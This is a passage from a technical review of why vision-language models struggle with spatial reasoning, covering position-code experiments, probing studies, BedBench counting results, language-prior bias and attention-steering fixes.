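The vertical part of the code also affects judgments of distance. Mirroring the rows changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which of two objects is nearer, while mirroring the columns changed 19.7%. Mirroring the rows mostly changed answers that had followed the shortcut Min and colleagues studied, that higher in the picture means farther away. Randomly reordering the rows had a similar but weaker effect, so the result shows that the shortcut depends on an intact code, not that mirroring reverses it.

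### How far the result goes

The high agreement on CV-Bench overstates how precisely the answers follow the code, because with two options, any disturbance that changes an answer produces the flipped-picture answer. Cui and colleagues checked this with reorderings that are not mirror images. Moving the columns sideways by half the grid changed 78–84% of the answers. When they shuffled the columns at random, shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed 19–31 percentage points more answers than shuffles that kept it. This difference shows an effect of direction, but shuffles that kept the order still changed 17–44% of the answers, so some of the effect comes from the disruption itself.

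What'sUp has four options, so an answer can change without becoming its opposite. The mirrored code turned 72–95% of the left-or-right answers into their opposites. If the edit only confused the models, about a third of the changed answers would be opposites. In the Qwen models, random shuffles mostly produced a smaller share than that. A half-grid shift also turned most changed answers into their opposites, as expected, because it swaps the left and right halves of the picture.

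In another check, Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew a box around an object described as being on the left or right, rather than choosing from fixed options. With the mirrored code, its box matched the one it drew for the flipped picture in 57.3% of 131 cases, compared with 3.8% with the normal code.

The edit does harm other abilities. The models could no longer read single printed words, although about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse order. Counting accuracy fell by 16–18 points in the two Qwen2.5-VL models. In some of its changed answers, the smaller of the two fell back on its habit of answering "left".

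All the models in the experiment had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the questions covered still pictures from the camera's viewpoint. The results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which now rarely confuse left and right, get their answers.

### Whether flattening is to blame

For left and right in a single picture, the evidence is against the flattening claim. By the time the tokens form a line, the encoder's position code has already shaped the numbers in each one. Similarly, someone who stacks theatre tickets can still tell who sat next to whom, because each ticket has its row and seat printed on it.

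However, mirroring the language model's own column numbers is a weak test in Qwen2.5-VL. That model assigns columns to the pairs that turn most slowly, so for a picture 36 tokens wide, the edit changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians, which is too little to have much effect. In InternVL3-2B, whose language model uses a one-dimensional position code, the same edit changed the angles by 0.32 radians on average and still altered only 2.5% of the answers.

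A finished model might ignore these positions only because its training made the encoder's code more useful. To test this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, trained new models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, combining Qwen3-VL's encoder with a text-only Qwen3 model and a new connector. One version had the usual row and column numbers in the language model. In another, all the visual tokens of a picture shared a single position, so the rotary code carried even less information about their locations than when they are numbered in a line.

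The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. "Spatial tests" is the mean of four benchmarks. For "strict boxes", the model must draw a box that almost exactly matches the correct one.

| Model | Spatial tests, usual positions | Spatial tests, one shared position | Strict boxes, usual positions | Strict boxes, one shared position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 34.9 | 35.4 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
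| 4 billion | 38.0 | 38.3 | 28.0 | 26.2 |

Removing the positions made no clear difference to the spatial tests and lowered the larger model's score on strict boxes by 1.8 points. All the spatial scores are low, so a benefit could still appear in stronger models.

Models trained with these positions rely on them for some tasks. When Liu and colleagues gave the visual tokens the same position in the released Qwen3-VL-8B, without retraining it, its average on the spatial tests fell only from 49.7% to 48.4%, but its success at drawing roughly correct boxes fell from 86.1% to 5.3%. The model apparently used its language model's positions to write coordinates but hardly needed them to answer multiple-choice questions about space.

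The version that scored best on the spatial tests kept the grid among the visual tokens but removed it when comparing words with patches. It gained 1.2 points in the smaller model and 1.3 in the larger one. Words have no row or column in the picture, and giving them one seems to make a model favour some parts of the picture for no good reason.

The order of the tokens may matter more where the encoder can't supply the layout. When Cui and colleagues cut pictures into two tiles and left out the reduced copy of the whole picture, InternVL3-2B's accuracy at telling left from right fell from 73.1% to 66.7%. Swapping the tiles lowered it to 63.0%. Without that copy, only the language model can tell which tile was on the left. With the copy included, as in the model's normal setting, mirroring the token order changed few answers.

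There are also signs that the models fall back on the order and numbering of tokens in the language model when the encoder lacks column information. With that information removed, mirroring both the order and the numbering changed about 30% of the answers that were still correct. This result comes from fewer than 50 questions in each of two models.

Mono-InternVL-2B, which processes pictures largely within the language model, may depend more on that model's positions. Zhang and colleagues found that its What'sUp score fell from 37.5% to 9.5% when they shuffled the language model's positions, and to 22.5% when they shuffled the visual positions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the original score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

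SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on spatial questions, which raised its accuracy on CV-Bench relations. Cui and colleagues swapped the image encoders and language models between it and the original model. The original encoder with SpatialLadder's language model achieved the whole gain. SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model did 4.1 points worse than the original model, perhaps because the two parts had not trained together. In this model at least, the extra training seems to have taught the language model to make better use of the information the encoder already provided.

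## Third explanation: the language model leaves visual information unused

SpatialLadder's gain came from its language model, and the third explanation attributes the weakness of VLMs in general to the language model too. According to this explanation, the encoder records what a question requires and the connector passes it on, but the language model bases its answer on something else. This mainly applies to questions with pictures. PerceptualQA may involve a related failure, since Qwen2.5-VL had a useful way of representing shapes it saw but did not apply it to shapes described in code.

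### From a probe to a diagnosis

Most of the evidence comes from cases where a probe reads a property correctly from a VLM's visual features, but the VLM answers questions about that property wrongly. The researchers conclude that the failure happens after the point where the probe found the information.

An early example is *Vision language models are blind* (2024), which tested models on simple drawings of circles and lines. The leading models of the time often failed, yet probes on the image encoders of two small open VLMs reached at least 99.47% accuracy on a task about two circles and another about counting line crossings. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports the same pattern for judging the slant of a textured surface. The VLMs did badly, but a probe recovered the slant almost perfectly from the encoder's first layer onward.

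*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison, for most of its tasks, without training a probe. In one task, the model sees a picture with a reference dot and a second picture with four dots, and must find the dot that marks the matching point. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its numbers for the reference patch with those for each of the four candidates and chose the most similar. They then put the question to a VLM built on the same, unchanged encoder, first with the pictures and then with a blank image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the DINOv2 encoder.

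| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points under new lighting or viewpoint | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching parts with the same use | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which of two objects is nearer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching art styles | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the different 3D object | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

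On most of these tasks, the VLM did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. It also chose the letters A to D in nearly the same proportions with both images, so many of its answers came from habits learned from text. Results were similar with the three other encoders in the study. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks but never produced the best VLM, which is a reason not to judge encoders by the scores of VLMs built on them.

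Fu and colleagues next looked for where in the VLM the errors arose. On the four tasks they traced through the model, the visual features stayed usable through the connector and most of the language model's layers. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped little, so the wording of the questions was not the main problem. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters each time. Tuning the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks. It also focused the model's attention on the marked points and spread its answers more evenly.

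The VLMs in the table combine a frozen encoder with Vicuna, a language model from 2023. Three widely used open models from that period, whose encoders were trained together with the rest of the model, showed the same drop. The one exception was InternVL, which could not make up for its encoder's poor performance on one task.

### What a probe's success leaves open

The main objection is that a probe may find information in a form that the language model can't use. The pixels of a photograph contain the answer to any question about what it shows, and a large enough network could extract it, but that doesn't mean a model given those pixels already has the answer in a usable form. A probe also has the advantage of being trained to detect a specific property, whereas the VLM has to find that property among everything else in the picture.

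The objection is weaker for simple readouts, because comparing two patches for similarity leaves little room for the probe to compute the answer itself. Fu and colleagues needed a trained readout only for distance. But even a simple readout can use information that the language model never uses.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) addressed the uncertainty by calculating limits on how often a probe could give misleading results. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. Their probe converts each visual token into a ranking of words and checks, for example, whether "yellow" ranks above other colours in the part of the image showing a yellow car. A second check tests whether the model has located the car.

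Let u be the share of wrong answers for which the model had the necessary visual evidence. The researchers also added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then failed to find the evidence. They assume that the probe would fail at least this often if the evidence were truly absent. Write m for the probe's failure rate on the original pictures and n for its rate on the noisy ones, both among the wrong answers. Errors without evidence make up a share 1 − u, and the probe fails on at least a fraction n of them, so m ≥ (1 − u) × n. Therefore

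u ≥ 1 − m / n.

For instance, if the probe fails on 16% of the original pictures and 70% of the noisy ones, at least 1 − 0.16/0.70 = 77% of the errors occurred even though the evidence was there.

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with the evidence present, estimate (%) | 84.4 | 70.0 |
| Errors with the evidence present, lower bound (%) | 77.5 | 61.0 |

The lower bound accounts for probe errors, but it depends on the assumption about noise. It also doesn't fully answer the objection, because information that a probe can extract reliably may still be somewhere the model doesn't use it. The study covers properties of single objects, and colour was the property that VLMs handled best in earlier comparisons, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for layout.

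### BedBench: counting coloured blocks

BedBench tests whether models can recover the exact structure of a 3D object. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* introduced it in October 2026, with 13 tasks on computer-generated objects and scenes. A typical object has 10 to 15 joined cubes in 4 to 12 colours and is shown from two opposite sides. Models fall furthest behind people when they have to state how many cubes there are of each colour, a task in which an answer is correct only if every number is right.

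Thirty volunteers each answered one question of this kind, and 28 answered correctly (93.3%). The best of the 16 models scored 7.2%. The human figure is uncertain, but a cautious estimate is still around 79%. The proprietary models tested were GPT-5, Grok-4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the test leaves out the strongest models of late 2026. On some easier judgments, such as whether an object fits into a container, the best models did better than the volunteers.

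Strict scoring doesn't explain the result. The 12 open models were off by 0.80 cubes per colour on average, worse than the 0.69 from always guessing the average count for that colour. When asked about one colour at a time, the models were 33.2% accurate on colours present in the object, compared with 32.5% when they gave all the counts together. A model that is right about a third of the time on each of eight colours, with independent errors, will get all eight right in about 0.33⁸, or 0.01%, of cases.

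The researchers examined Qwen3.5-27B most closely. The table gives the percentage of objects for which every count was correct.

| Test of Qwen3.5-27B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model, two views of the 3D object | 3.0 |
| Model, the same cubes laid out as flat tiles | 52.4 |
| Probe on the image encoder's output | 61.7 |
| Probe on the connector's output | 65.0 |
| Model after fine-tuning on 800 objects | 68.6 |

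The model can count coloured squares on flat tiles fairly well. Many of its errors on the tiles came from confusing gold with yellow, and treating the two as one colour raised its score to 89.8%. Doing the same for the 3D object raised the score only to 6.0%. The tiles remove several difficulties at once, including hidden faces and the need to combine two views, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

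The probe reads the same visual tokens that the language model receives. Probes that averaged the features of all patches and trained on only 100 objects never got more than 3.5% of the objects right. The successful probes could select patches and trained on 800 objects, and their scores were still rising at 800. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the tokens lack the information.

The comparison between 65.0% and 3.0% exaggerates the language model's weakness, because the probe was trained on 800 examples of the task and the language model on none. When the researchers trained the language model on the same 800 examples, keeping the encoder and connector frozen, it did slightly better than the probe. The visual tokens evidently contained the counts, and the language model could learn to use them. This brings the third explanation closer to the first, since the model lacked training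 on this kind of question.

That training did not carry over to a closely related question. Asked which colours were most common, the fine-tuned model answered 35.0% of the questions correctly from the pictures and 74.2% when the prompt included its own counts as text. For objects whose counts it had got exactly right, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. The model could work out the answer from written counts but often did not do so from the picture. Open models without this training were also inconsistent. Their answers about the most common colours matched their own counts for only 21.6% of the objects, and their answers about the total number of cubes matched the sum of their counts no more often than chance.

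Longer reasoning helped when a model could write down the steps. Letting the open models reason raised their accuracy at counting the number of different colours by 13.9 points on average, but their accuracy on exact counts per colour rose only from 0.7% to 1.0%. With the largest reasoning budget, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B averaged 19.8% accuracy on the total number of cubes, down from 37.4% without reasoning. Of 44 sampled written explanations that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the picture, which the models seldom corrected.

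Without the pictures, all three models tested answered 3 to every question about how many floors of the object were visible, which was right 43% of the time. On a question about connected colours, the answer 0 was right 51% of the time. Giving the same answer every time cannot produce a high score on exact counts per colour, so that task is a better test of whether a model uses the picture.

### Following a position through the language model

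Researchers can avoid the objection to probes by editing the information inside a model and checking whether its answer changes. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to positions in 11 open VLMs of up to 14 billion parameters.

They ran each model on a photograph and on its mirror image, with the same question about left and right. Then they replaced some of the numbers from the first run with those from the second. Replacing the numbers for the visual tokens changed the answer only in the early layers. Replacing those for the words of the question had more effect in later layers, and replacing only those for the words that name the objects mattered in just a few middle layers. So information about a dog's position seems to move from the visual tokens to the word "dog", and from there to the answer.

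To isolate the position, Kang and colleagues used the following steps:

1. They placed an object at each of 16 points on a 4 by 4 grid and recorded the model's numbers for the object's name in the question.
2. They subtracted the average over the 16 points, which removes most of what the numbers say about the object itself.
3. They averaged the remainders over many objects, which gave one vector for each point on the grid.
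4. In questions about ordinary photographs, they changed the vector at the object's name from one side of the grid to the other.

The last step reversed the model's preference between "left" and "right" in 64.6% of cases in the median model, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size. The position vectors therefore influence the answers, although much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. A linear formula could also predict most of the variation in these vectors from the position code, which fits Cui and colleagues' finding that mirroring the encoder's code reverses left and right.

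The same method gives evidence against the idea that the language model usually has the right position but fails to use it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, wrong answers tended to go with wrong position vectors, so the later layers were using the information they had. Hiding the object in the photograph affected LLaVA less on questions it got wrong, which suggests that its encoder had not found the object. Llama showed no such difference, and Kang and colleagues attribute its weakness to the transfer of information from the visual tokens to the words. This transfer happens inside the language model, so Llama's errors still support the third explanation, while LLaVA's support the second.

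Training can target the transfer. The researchers fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on artificial pictures and also rewarded it for having the correct position vector at the object's name. The model then answered 91% of the left–right questions about ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 85% after the same training without that reward.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, examined at which layers the position vectors affect the answer. They asked ten open VLMs to choose which quarter of a picture an object was in, and pushed the vector at the object's name towards a different quarter. In every model, the edit had almost no effect in the early layers and began to change answers from the middle layers onward.

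The effect of the edit also depended on the wording of the request. The table shows how much more often the edit moved answers to the chosen quarter than a random edit did, in percentage points. The three requests were to think step by step, to describe where the object is, and to answer with only the letter. The figures come from the layer where the edit worked best with the request to describe where the object is.

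| Model | Think step by step | Describe where it is | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.0 | 16.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.0 | 40.3 | 6.9 |

In eight of the ten models, the edit almost never changed the answer when the prompt asked the model to think step by step. When the prompt asked for a description of the object's location instead, the edit affected the answer again in all ten. The contrast for Janus is smaller than it looks, because the edit's effect reached 32.5 points at a different layer when the prompt asked for only a letter.

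Wang and Xu measured the model's next token immediately after the question. A model asked to reason step by step isn't about to give a letter at that point, so the zeros don't mean that it has discarded the position. Wang and Xu also checked three models at the step where the models wrote their answers, and there the edit again raised the score of the chosen option. In Janus, however, steering didn't change the accuracy of the written answers, so an effect on the next token doesn't always carry over to the final answer.

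### When the loss is in the encoder after all

Some comparisons of encoders with VLMs give different results for layout than for recognition. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) followed information through several VLMs. On ordinary photographs, probes for BLIP-2, an older VLM, were 98.0% accurate on the encoder's output and 99.0% on the connector's. Accuracy fell to 57.6% for a probe on the language model's final internal numbers and to 38.0% for the model's written answers. The language model also caused the losses on counting. For spatial questions, however, *Response Wide Shut?* traces the low scores to encoders that record arrangement poorly.

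*Blinded by Language* reports a similar split. Multimodal models were 10–15% less accurate than their own encoders at recognising objects but considerably better at counting and at identifying relations between things. The paper attributes part of the recognition deficit to scoring, since a model that writes its answer can lose marks for the format. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, goes further and argues that a strong language model makes up for some of the weaknesses of CLIP-style encoders.

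These results conflict with the high scores that Li and colleagues obtained in *Readout Blindness* by comparing the positions of individual patches. The readout method may explain much of the difference. Averaging over the picture loses the arrangement, as BedBench's averaging probes lost the counts, so an encoder can look poor at layout in one study and good in another.

### What is usual in place of what is visible

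If visual information reaches the answer only weakly, the language prior has more influence. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose a shoe has four stripes where the brand normally has three. By the rule for combining evidence,

odds of four = (how much better the picture fits four than three) × (odds of four before looking).

If a model has learned from text that such shoes have three stripes 99 times out of 100, the odds of four stripes are 1 to 99 before it uses the picture. A picture that fits four stripes 20 times better than three raises those odds to only 20 to 99, so "three" is still the better guess. The picture would have to fit four stripes more than 99 times better than three for "four" to be the better guess. A model can therefore take the picture into account and still give the usual answer.

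*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses this kind of test, with altered logos such as an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe or an Audi badge with a fifth ring. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) extends the test to several areas, editing pictures so that they contradict what is usual and sorting each answer into correct, usual but wrong, or something else. It also tests the models on the unedited pictures, which they generally answered correctly. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers to the edited pictures, then the percentage of usual but wrong answers.

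| Kind of question | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | 57.7 / 36.5 | 62.3 / 36.2 | 31.9 / 62.1 | 74.4 / 23.1 |
| Counting | 15.1 / 84.5 | 19.5 / 73.7 | 14.8 / 83.2 | 13.0 / 85.8 |
| Fashion | 44.3 / 54.5 | 42.6 / 56.0 | 32.5 / 65.7 | 27.3 / 72.6 |
| Industry | 85.1 / 14.5 | 67.3 / 32.3 | 51.7 / 48.1 | 53.6 / 46.1 |
| Medicine | 31.5 / 66.3 | 41.5 / 56.8 | 27.2 / 72.1 | 33.1 / 66.4 |

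When the models were wrong, they nearly always gave the usual answer. GPT-5 miscounted in 84.9% of the edited pictures, and in all but 0.4% of cases its wrong count was the normal one. Larger models were not reliably better. The larger Qwen3-VL model was much better at noticing whether something was present but slightly worse at counting and at questions about fashion. All four models date from 2025.

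The experiment shows that the model answers from prior knowledge, but not whether it registered the fourth stripe, since it could answer "three" either way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) separates the two cases. It uses 469 recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and analyses only those for which a model names the visible colour when asked what it sees and the normal colour when asked what is usual. The model has therefore certainly registered the visible colour of each object analysed.

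*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports a similar result for altered versions of classic optical illusions. Many VLMs kept the same answer after the picture had changed, so a good score on the familiar version may reflect memory. The habits of answering "right hand" and of treating the higher object as the farther one may also reflect memory, but of what is common in pictures generally rather than of a single well-known object.

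In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models compared things much better when they had names for them, although probes found enough information for both kinds. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. This suggests that a VLM often turns what it sees into words and then compares the words, which works for a cup and a plate but works badly for a bent finger or a half-turned letter, which have no common names.

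### Turning attention towards the picture

If the language model overlooks part of the picture, researchers can try to make it look there. For each token it processes, a language model distributes attention over the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. One way to strengthen a region is to add a constant b to the scores of its visual tokens before the model converts the scores to weights. A region with a share p of the attention then receives

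p eᵇ / (p eᵇ + 1 − p).

With p = 5% and eᵇ = 4, its share rises to about 17%, and the other tokens lose the difference.

In all layers, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every word of the text to the image area showing the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which their probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. In one case the model changed its answer about an object's material from wood to glass. The difference between the two rates supports their diagnosis, but the method left about three quarters of the errors with evidence present uncorrected. It also needs someone to mark the object beforehand, so it is more useful for testing the explanation than for fixing the model.

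Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use the model's own attention instead of marking. The deeper layers often attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong, so the method finds that region and masks other parts of the picture. Without any training, this improved accuracy in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Fu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models had learned by themselves to attend to the marked points, which is further evidence that attending to the right place is part of the solution.

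Attending to the right region probably helps less with spatial relations than with colours. Identifying the colour of a traffic light requires information from one region, while judging whether a cup is left of a plate requires information from two, as well as knowing which object is the reference. Many of the left–right errors that Cui and colleagues studied may come from confusion about the reference, which stronger attention to both objects would not fix.
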